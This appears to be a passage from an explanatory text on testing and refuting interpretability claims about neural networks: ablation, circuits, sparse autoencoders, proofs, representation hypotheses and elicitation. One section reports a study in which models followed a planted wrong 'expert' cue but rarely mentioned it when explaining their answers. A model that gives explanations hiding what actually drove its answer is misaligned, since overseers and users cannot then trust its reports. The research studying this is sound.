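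Other researchers measure selectivity instead. A class-selective neuron responds much more to some classes of input than to others, for example strongly to cats and hardly at all to trucks. Morcos and colleagues used ablation and other techniques to test whether networks rely on such neurons to recognize the classes they respond to. They found that highly selective neurons were no more important than neurons with no clear preference, and perhaps less. Amjad and colleagues confirmed this for single neurons, but when they ablated many neurons together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial. Results in language models also conflict. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others, but when Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

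Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with that neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks with a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that penalizes class selectivity. They report that networks could largely do without class selectivity, and that reducing it sometimes improved accuracy.

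The claim "networks need class-selective neurons to reach this accuracy" covers every network of a given kind, so one network that reaches the accuracy without them refutes it. An ordinary network, which does have selective neurons, may still use them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore go further than the counterexample supports when they suggest that class selectivity may be a red herring for understanding networks.

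### The ladder from "very weak" to "strong"

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis by rewriting one about feature-selective neurons in four steps. The table shortens their wording and adds what would refute each version.

| Step | Hypothesis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function | Nothing definite, since "foundation" could mean many things |
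| Weak | If selectivity is important, the network has feature-selective neurons | A search that finds none |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, ablating single selective neurons lowers accuracy | No drop in accuracy |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, lowers accuracy on inputs with that feature in proportion to their selectivity | A drop unrelated to selectivity |

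The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions than on single neurons. If the rival is right, ablating a curve-selective direction should reduce accuracy more than ablating single neurons.

Each hypothesis on the ladder clearly improves on the one before. The weak hypothesis is falsifiable but nearly useless, because some neurons will look selective by chance and it doesn't specify how many to expect. The later versions predict what an intervention will do. Leavitt and Morcos praise Bau and colleagues for a result of this kind, in which switching groups of units on and off in an image generator controlled whether windows or people appeared in the images.

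Both experiments in the top step are ablations. Leavitt and Morcos write that these experiments separate necessity from sufficiency, but they explain in the same paper that single-neuron ablation can't show whether selectivity is sufficient, or whether a network needs to learn it.

No single neuron can settle even the strong hypothesis, which predicts a trend across neurons and so allows exceptions. If a critic finds a highly curve-selective neuron whose removal causes no drop, that neuron can count as an exception. The hypothesis also sets no minimum for how closely the drop must follow selectivity.

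To make one neuron decisive, the author has to turn the trend into a claim about every neuron in a fixed network. Let s(n) be neuron n's curve selectivity on a published index from 0 to 1. Take a published set of 2,000 pictures of round objects, and let E be the number that the intact network mislabels and E(n) the number it mislabels with neuron n set to zero. The claim could then be:

for every neuron n in layer 4 with s(n) ≥ 0.8: E(n) − E ≥ 20

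The claim is false if removing even one selective neuron adds fewer than 20 errors. Twenty more errors would lower accuracy by one percentage point. Sampling error doesn't apply, because the claim is only about these 2,000 pictures.

The rewritten claim is probably false for most ordinary classifiers. The ablation results for class-selective neurons are evidence against it, and the sentiment neuron was a counterexample to a similar idea in language. A claim about the whole group is more plausible, for example that setting all the curve-selective neurons to zero adds at least 200 errors. One run could refute that claim too. The test would need a null control, such as ablating an equally large group of other neurons with similar activity, because removing many neurons may damage a network whatever those neurons do. A claim that removing the group changes the label of all 2,000 pictures would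 be false even if 99.9% of the labels changed, because the other two pictures would be counterexamples.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

One reason a selective neuron can be dispensable is that another neuron does the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, gives a minimal example. A tiny network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

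A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

If two components, A and B, carry the same signal, ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other still carries it. Researchers normally test a candidate circuit, the set of components thought to produce the behavior, by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays correct. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple.

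A different intervention does distinguish the explanations. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation "only B matters" predicts 0, so this result refutes it. Forcing B to 1 refutes "only A matters" in the same way, and only the explanation with both units fits both results. The choice of intervention is obvious in this example, but in a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal them.

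*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that many causal interpretations are underdetermined, meaning that several features seem to influence a behaviour and there is no principled way to tell which is the true cause. It adds that intervening on a feature often changes other behaviours too, and that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one example, a "refusal" feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

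They illustrate underdetermination with an imagined translation model whose training data includes no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would make the model biased, or men, which would not. Both interpretations predict the same activations on text like the training data.

Lee and colleagues conclude that such interpretations are often unfalsifiable. That is true of an interpretation with no stated domain, because its author can dismiss any failure as outside the intended setting. But "this neuron activates if and only if the text refers to a doctor" is falsifiable, because it would be false if the neuron activated on a sentence about a male nurse. The interpretation survived only because nobody had tested it on text where the two readings predict different activations.

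In a 2019 dispute, critics found a counterexample and the two sides disagreed about what it refuted. Many language networks of the time used attention, which gives each word in a text a weight and averages information from the words according to those weights. Researchers displayed the weights as heatmaps and treated highly weighted words as the reason for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, very different weights should change it. For each text, they kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost the same. They often found very different weights that did this. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but moving the weight to uninformative words left the prediction unchanged.

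This has the structure of an adversarial attack. The claim is that every sufficiently different set of weights changes the prediction, so finding one that doesn't refutes it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter accepted that the alternative weights existed but disputed what Jain and Wallace concluded from them. Jain and Wallace had edited the weights separately for each text after training. A real network learns its weights together with everything else, so a trained network might never produce the edited ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed harder tests, including training whole networks to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. The new weights were usually less useful than the originals when plugged into a simpler model. They also found that on two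 news datasets, equal weights for all words worked almost as well as learned ones, so attention had little to explain there.

Jain and Wallace's counterexamples refute the claim that a prediction depends on one particular set of attention weights, but not the claim that the weights are one reasonable explanation among several, or a claim limited to weights that a trained network would produce. Researchers who displayed attention heatmaps had rarely specified which of these claims they meant, so both sides could defend their titles.

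### Networks with nothing to find

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty tests comes out positive when there is no real effect.

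*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking interpretability methods on networks that can't contain the mechanism in question, such as copies with random weights. Suppose a probe reaches some accuracy on the trained network. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B randomized copies and computes

p = (1 + number of copies on which the probe does at least as well) / (B + 1)

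With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the usual threshold.

The paper applies this to the language model BERT, using 100 randomized copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomized copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so comparing the probes only with guessing would wrongly suggest that the trained layers compute it.

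Trained networks can pass such a test. In the model Pythia-160m, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The word representations at the model's input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Randomized layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on the input and, by the final layers, clearly outperformed the randomized ones. This is decent evidence that training added something, although it doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates for anything.

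### A planted cue and three controls

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used null controls to test a claim about what a language model uses when it explains an answer. The model may draw on whatever caused the answer, or it may only construct a plausible story. Eftekharizadeh planted a known cause by beginning each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions with a sentence stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong.

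The cue raised the rate at which three models chose the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline near 22%. When asked afterward why they had chosen it, two of the models mentioned the expert in under 2% of explanations and the third, Qwen3-8B, in 6.4%. A model could still use the cue in producing its explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for three kinds of evidence and used a separate control for each.

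The first kind of claim is attribution, which is that a few components account for most of an effect. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, so the control was a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. On one set of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of the random set. But on a separate set of questions, meant to check whether the measurement was sensitive enough, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0, and a second check also failed.

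The next test was transport, a form of activation patching. Inserting activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the model's output by 0.194 on the study's scale. Inserting activations from a run in which the cue named a different option moved it by 0.189. Most of the effect therefore came from inserting foreign activations, regardless of which option the cue had named.

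The third kind of evidence looked the most convincing. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted which option the cue had named. In Llama-3.2-3B they reached an R² of 0.95, meaning that they accounted for 95% of the relevant variation in activations the fit had not used. To find out whether the explanation depended on a direction, Eftekharizadeh erased it. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, erasing replaces h with

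h − (h · v)v

which removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone.

Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B moved the next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation 0.28% as far as changing the cue itself would. This effect was tiny but clearly above zero, and it was the largest in the study. In all three repetitions it was also larger than the effect of erasing a random direction matched to the overall shape of the activations. That is a common control, and the result would have passed a test that used only this control. The stricter control was a direction fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which option the cue named. Erasing that direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size. The result failed because the rule fixed before the test required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%.

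The other two models also failed. Qwen3-1.7B showed no effect, and Qwen3-8B showed about 0.01% of the effect of a real cue change.

Eftekharizadeh later ran a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules, and it passed on one measure. This measure sets the direction to the value it would have if the cue had named a different option, rather than erasing it. The effect was about 0.05% of the effect of a real cue change, and it beat both controls in all three repetitions. But the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as the scrambled-label control's and twelve times as large as the random control's, so their size could explain the difference. Changing the named option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, and the experiment couldn't separate the two. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both alternative explanations and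 didn't change the rule.

Under the study's own rule, a failed control shows only that a claim is "not established". "The explanation draws on the cue" means that some pathway leads from the cue to the explanation, and failing to find one in one place doesn't show that none exists. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which tends to be near the input. The explanation may draw on the cue somewhere else, or in a form that a single direction can't capture. The controls do refute the narrower claim that a high R² or a successful patch is enough by itself to show that the explanation uses the cue, because Llama-3.2-3B is a counterexample.

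### Bars fixed before the analysis

The 50% limit mattered because Eftekharizadeh had set it in advance. Without it, a researcher could have called the remaining 24 to 39% of the effect a partial success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* goes further, setting four numerical thresholds for a complete explanation of a toy network with about 104,000 weights that reads strings of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested.

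The bar for behaviour is an average divergence below 0.0001 between the explanation's output probabilities and the network's. The bar for the weights is a squared error below 0.001 even where the match is worst. The other two bars are correlations above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects, one for patching components and one for ablating them.

The network's divergence was 1.74 times the limit, so it failed the behaviour test. The paper reports this as a near-miss and traces most of the divergence to the output for nesting depth, where the network spreads its probability over neighbouring depths. The explanation passed the other three tests, but those passes mean very little, as the paper admits. The explanation was the trained network itself with labels attached to its parts, so its weights matched perfectly. The method for predicting patching and ablation effects was also mathematically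 equivalent to measuring them. Setting a threshold honestly and in advance therefore doesn't ensure that the explanation could fail the test.

The bars became informative when the author applied the explanation to four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. Three met the behaviour bar. But even after a search for the best alignment, the worst weight errors were more than 260 times the limit, and the correlations for component effects were between 0.52 and 0.69.

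According to the paper, the networks compute the same function in different internal coordinates. A tool fitted to one network's activations described another's less accurately than guessing their average, until the author rotated the second network's activations to match the first. The same correction worked for nine versions of a 70-million-weight language model, though nobody has tested it on the largest models. If the result holds more widely, "this neuron detects curves" may be true of one trained network and false of another that behaves almost identically, so anyone making such a claim has to specify the exact weights.

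## Interpretability claims that must hold on every input

An explanation of a neural network can match the network well on average and still be wrong about some inputs. Write M(x) for the network's output on an input x, and E(x) for the output that the explanation predicts. The most demanding claim about the explanation has the same form as a robustness claim:

for every x in the domain: the distance between M(x) and E(x) is at most d

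One input with a larger distance refutes this claim. Researchers more often report the average distance over a test set, which a few large exceptions barely change. Anyone who hopes to use the explanation to catch rare, dangerous behaviour needs to know about those exceptions.

### Circuits and replacement networks

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the activations at each word separately. A circuit consists of some of these components and the connections between them. Researchers test a circuit, as before, by ablating the rest of the model.

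The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network whose units are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h at one layer, turns them into a much longer list of features, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

features = φ(W h + b)
reconstruction = V · features + c ≈ h

The function φ sets most features to zero, so only a few describe each word. One autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 activations into 24,576 features. A transcoder has the same design, but it takes an MLP's input and approximates the MLP's output. In both cases, another language model usually labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it.

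These labels describe the replacement network, and they are true of the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites two reasons for doubt from other groups. In a null control, labels from autoencoders trained on models with random weights got similar scores to labels from autoencoders trained on trained models. Separately, two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features.

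### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method published in 2022, turns a hypothesis about a network into many experiments. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and states which component of the network carries out each step. In Redwood's example, a network takes three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number don't matter.

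If that is right, many activations are interchangeable. Suppose the network is processing (5, 6, 7). The researcher can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The same swap isn't allowed for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's activation can come from any input. The full procedure makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

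1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. Start at the output. For each component that feeds into it and has a step in the diagram, pick a random input on which that step has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the components that supposedly don't matter, take the activations from a random input.
4. Work back towards the start of the network in the same way, using the input picked in step 2 as the new reference for that component.
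5. Compute the output from the swapped activations, score it against the correct answer for the original reference input, and average over many repetitions.

If the average score stays the same, the hypothesis passes. Redwood replaces activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zero, because a component's activation may never be zero in normal use.

Redwood tried this on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They measured the network's loss, a penalty that is highest for confident mistakes. The intact network had a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling its answers raised that to 4.30. The first hypothesis was that two attention heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. With the swaps this hypothesis allowed, the loss was 0.52, so it "recovered" 88% of the difference, or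 (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003).

But the hypothesis left out that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. Adding this check raised the figure to 93%. The researchers could not have known from the 88% figure that a check was missing. The average also hid a large difference in loss, which was 0.25 on unbalanced strings and 1.31 on balanced ones. The percentage is also hard to interpret. A more detailed hypothesis recovered 72% with a loss of 1.22, but about 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always answered "26% likely to be balanced" would have had a loss of only 0.57.

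Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. The test only checks whether a component distinguishes the same groups of inputs as the step in the diagram, so "greater than 3" and "not greater than 3" would get the same result. The final comparison is between averages, so swaps that improve some answers can offset swaps that ruin others. A large increase in loss is good evidence against a hypothesis, but the increase can be small even when the hypothesis fails completely on a few inputs.

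### The worst inputs for three circuits

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. After "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". According to the published explanation, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name.

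In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for inputs on which this circuit and two others behave least like the full model. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The docstring circuit, found in a smaller model, predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

For each task, they sampled 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 "corrupted" ones, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. Combining them gave a million pairs. For each pair, they compared the model's probabilities for the next word, M(w), with the circuit's, C(w), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

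D = Σ M(w) ln(M(w) / C(w))

The divergence is zero if the model and the circuit agree exactly. If the model is certain of one word, a divergence of D means that the circuit gives that word a probability of e^−D.

The researchers who found the circuits had used milder pairs. In the name task, for example, the corrupted sentence had the same place and object as the ordinary one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested both kinds of pair.

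| Task | Any pair: average | Any pair: worst | Milder pairs: average | Milder pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

When any pair was allowed, the name circuit did badly even on average. In the worst case, the input describes Sean giving away a basketball after he and Tiffany go to the house. The model continues with "Tiffany" and the circuit with "them". A divergence of 14.64 corresponds to the circuit assigning a probability of about one in 2.3 million to a word the model is certain of.

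A defender of the circuit could object that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso changed the test. They reply that the explanation doesn't use the place or the object, so replacing them shouldn't matter. That is a fair argument against the verbal explanation, but the milder pairs are the relevant evidence for the circuit as its discoverers tested it. On those pairs, the average did hide failures. The average of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the model's word, while the worst case corresponds to about one in 6,800 and is more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In one of the bad cases, Jacob gives away a necklace after having fun with Stephen. The model names "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit names "Jacob".

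The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases among the unrestricted pairs, it gave the highest probability to the same year as the model did.

Some of the failures have a pattern. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" although the ordinary input had no such parameter. In the names task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but the four with a kiss all come from one sentence, and the remaining four pairs involve a basketball. A breakdown by object over the whole sample supports their suspicion better, since the circuit also does especially badly on kisses and necklaces there. They have no explanation of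 the mechanism.

Despite its name, the method samples inputs at random and doesn't adjust them to increase the divergence. The true worst case may be worse than the worst one found, particularly since the sentences mention only eight different objects. The paper also shows how to put a statistical limit on all but the rarest failures. With 1,049 independent measurements, for example, the sixth largest is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, which leaves the remaining 1% of inputs without a limit.

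This evidence refutes the claim that the name and docstring circuits reproduce the model's choice of word on every input of the task, but not the claim that the circuits match the model well on average under the milder test. A circuit may also include parts it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

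### Explanations that yield a proof

A proof can rule out bad inputs that sampling might miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by whether it helps prove that a network is accurate. They trained 151 small networks, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

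Standard interpretability methods showed that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, as they are in about 0.01% of inputs.

To turn an explanation of a network into a proof, researchers write a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights, and prove that b can't exceed the true accuracy of any network of this design. Running the program on a particular network gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. The explanation makes the program faster by reducing how much it has to check. Causal scrubbing would use random values for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, but a proof has to assume the values that lower accuracy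 the most.

One of the proofs reduces the number of inputs the program has to check. In the input (12, 50, 31, 7), for example, the largest number is 50 and the last is 7. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on every related input that contains 50, 7 and at most one of the other two values, it is also right on the original. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 31 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The program then only has to check inputs with at most three different values.

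This proof guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average, with about four million times less computation than checking every input. Proofs that used the whole explanation needed about 16 times less computation than this one, but the best of the main variants guaranteed only 70.2%. Without one mathematical trick for bounding sums, that fell to 34.9%, and some variants guaranteed practically nothing. The networks were equally accurate throughout, so a weak guarantee is not a counterexample. It may mean that the explanation is poor or that the proof wastes information. There is some evidence that the explanation matters, because among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks closer to the simplified version in the explanation.

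The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that small unexplained errors add up. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of three matrices that together determine the attention weights. The error from each simplification was small, but they couldn't explain why the errors didn't reinforce one another, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors did. The assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They expect the same problem in larger networks and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst possible ones. Their networks also had no MLP, and their task, finding the largest of four numbers, has an exact definition of a correct answer, unlike most of what people want from a language model.

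### Feature lists under rephrasing

Ladner and Althoff apply the "every input" standard to sparse autoencoders and transcoders in real, though small, language models. They define a replacement network as δ-equivalent to the model at a given layer if it stays within δ of the model over a whole set H of activations. For an autoencoder, the condition is

for every h in H: ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

and for a transcoder it is

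for every h in H: ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

No number in the reconstruction may be off by more than δ, because the distance is ℓ∞, as in the attacks on image classifiers.

They built H from 1,000 sentences in a standard collection of Wikipedia text. In each sentence, they chose a target word with several dictionary meanings and changed the words before it. The mildest change replaces one word with a synonym, the next replaces all the content words before the target, and the strongest has a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the model's activations at the target word for each version, then took the smallest box that contains all these activations. The box covers every combination of values between the lowest and highest recorded for each activation.

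A gradient attack then searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those for the original sentence. Ladner and Althoff measure the overlap between two sets of features with the Jaccard index J, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 20 share k features, then

J = k / (40 − k), so k = 40J / (1 + J)

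The table gives the overlap in the worst layer of each model, with the approximate number of shared features in brackets.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 (8.5) | 0.05 (1.9) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 (16.5) | 0.38 (11.0) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 (15.3) | 0.33 (9.9) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 (12.6) | 0.20 (6.7) |
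| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 (14.2) | 0.30 (9.2) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 (12.8) | 0.20 (6.7) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 (14.0) | 0.33 (9.9) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 (14.4) | 0.21 (6.9) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 (10.8) | 0.12 (4.3) |

The GPT-2 autoencoder is by far the worst. Most of the others kept more than half of their top features in the one-synonym test, but only GPT-2's transcoder did so in the full-rephrasing test.

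These figures are upper limits on the true worst-case overlap, since a better attack might find a point with less overlap. For a lower limit, Ladner and Althoff calculate the lowest and highest values each feature can take in the box. A feature certainly stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. At layer 6 of GPT-2, only 2 to 3 of the original 20 features passed this test, even after they retrained the autoencoder to be more stable. The other 17 or 18 might also stay in the top 20 throughout the box, but nobody has proved that they do.

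They used similar methods to find how large δ has to be. An attack gives a value that is too small for the claim to be true, and a verification program gives a value for which it is certainly true. They could certify an error below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, about the size of the changes that the rephrasings caused in the model's own activations. Both the certified errors and the errors found by attacks were larger at later layers, so a weak verification program isn't the only cause.

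Retraining reduced the certified error at layer 6 by about 90%, but the typical value was still around 50, for boxes that typically extended only 0.7 to either side of their centre. For boxes extending 0.01 to either side, retraining raised the typical certified error from 11.0 to 30.4. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement network faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", without giving a number. An author who wants the claim to be refutable has to choose a threshold for δ before running the attack.

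### What a changed feature list refutes

If someone claims that an autoencoder's top features stay the same throughout the box, one point with different top features refutes the claim. That doesn't show the autoencoder is unfaithful, because the model's computation may also differ at that point. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If a synonym changes what the model is doing, a faithful explanation should change too. Ladner and Althoff accept this, and attribute the small number of certified features partly to the model's lack of robustness.

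Stable features don't prove faithfulness either. The example given is a replacement network in which the same harmless features are always active, whatever the model does. Its overlap would be 1, but it would be worthless as an explanation.

A better claim would hold the model's behaviour fixed. For a stated list of synonym replacements, it could be:

for every version x′ of sentence x: if the model's top prediction is the same for x and x′, at least 15 of the top 20 features are the same

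A single sentence could refute this claim, and it would be hard to blame the model for the failure. The model could still have reached the same prediction by a different route, so a stricter author might also require its activations to stay close. The published overlaps don't separate the paraphrases that changed GPT-2's prediction from the 79% that didn't.

The attack's points may not all be fair counterexamples, because the attack can stop anywhere in the box, including at points between two words' activations, which no sentence produces. If two versions of a sentence differ in all 768 activations, the box around them has 2^768 corners, and only two of those corners come from the sentences. An attack that succeeds at any other point refutes the claim that Ladner and Althoff formally define, which is about the box, but it does not refute a claim about sentences. As with image classifiers,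 a critic has to stay within the set that the claim covers.

The box is much more useful for proofs. Every recorded paraphrase is inside it, so anything proved for the whole box is true of all of them. To refute a claim about rephrasing, a critic should instead search through actual synonyms and publish the sentence they find. That search is slower, because the number of combinations grows rapidly with sentence length, but anyone could check the result. People could still dispute the sentence, since dictionary synonyms don't always preserve a word's meaning in context.

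### The linear representation hypothesis

Single cases have also refuted the strong version of a much more general claim, the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, neural networks encode concepts as directions in their activations, and the further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The strong version is that every network encodes every concept only in this way, so a single concept encoded differently in one network is enough to refute it.

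Joshua Engels and colleagues offered one in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). They found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, day d lies near the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The circle keeps all consecutive days next to each other, including Sunday and Monday, which a line can't do. It also doesn't split into two independent one-dimensional features, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues checked that the models use the circle by moving the activations to a different point on it, which changed the models' answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday.

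Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of exception, described in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks stored items at different positions by size instead of direction. A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose each item is +1 or −1, and the network stores three of them as

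a + 0.1b + 0.01c

For +1, −1, +1, the total is 0.91, and its sign gives the first item. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, whose sign gives the second. Adding 0.1 then leaves 0.01, whose sign gives the third. All three items lie along the same direction. Larger networks trained on the same task did use separate directions.

Interpretability researcher Chris Olah restated the hypothesis in a July 2024 note, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* In his version, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature changes its intensity. A feature may have more than one dimension, so the circle of days is no longer a counterexample. Engels and colleagues later changed their paper's title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which makes a similar distinction.

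The restatement doesn't help with the recurrent networks. They encode an item's position by its size, so shrinking an item to a tenth of its size changes its position rather than weakening it. A defender can still limit the hypothesis to large networks, or say that networks encode most concepts linearly. A single counterexample in a large language model could refute the first claim. Testing the second would require counting concepts, and there is no agreed way to do that.

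Later work has found more curved representations in language models. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that several models represent numbers on a helix and use it to add, and researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text along a curve. But a circular representation doesn't by itself show how a model calculates. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues report that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Ladner and Althoff cite this paper as an example of circuit discovery.

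## Claims that a model cannot do a task

Whether a language model succeeds at a task depends partly on how someone asks. A change in the wording of a prompt can turn failure into success, and so can a worked example, a second attempt, or permission to reason in writing before answering. The claim that model M cannot do task T covers all of these:

for every way of asking e: M fails at T when someone asks it by e

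One way of asking that works is a counterexample. No run of failures proves the claim, because there is always another prompt to try.

### From testing programs to prompting models

Programmers have the same problem. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, asked how anyone could check a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". But *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input if a program accepts only a few.

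In July 2020, soon after early users got access to the language model GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen made a similar remark about text generation, quoted in the online discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020): "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that when GPT-3 "failed" him, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked. arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020) also concludes that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

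A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, just as a single failed test refutes the claim that a program is correct. The model's failures are consistent with the claim but do not prove it, just as passing tests does not prove a program correct.

Dijkstra's solution was to prove the mechanism correct from its structure instead of treating it as a black box. Researchers have proved some claims of inability in a similar way. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, cite proofs that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can't solve certain problems without writing out intermediate steps. But they add that how much these limits matter in practice is unclear for models with more than a hundred layers.

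### Limiting the claim to stated methods

Just as a robustness claim needs a threat model, a claim of inability has to specify how much help a critic may give the model. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, sampling or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to get a model's best performance on a task. Let E be a class of elicitation methods and B a budget for each, such as a number of tokens (words or pieces of words), attempts or training examples. The testable claim is then

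for every method e in E that costs at most B: score(M, e, T) < s

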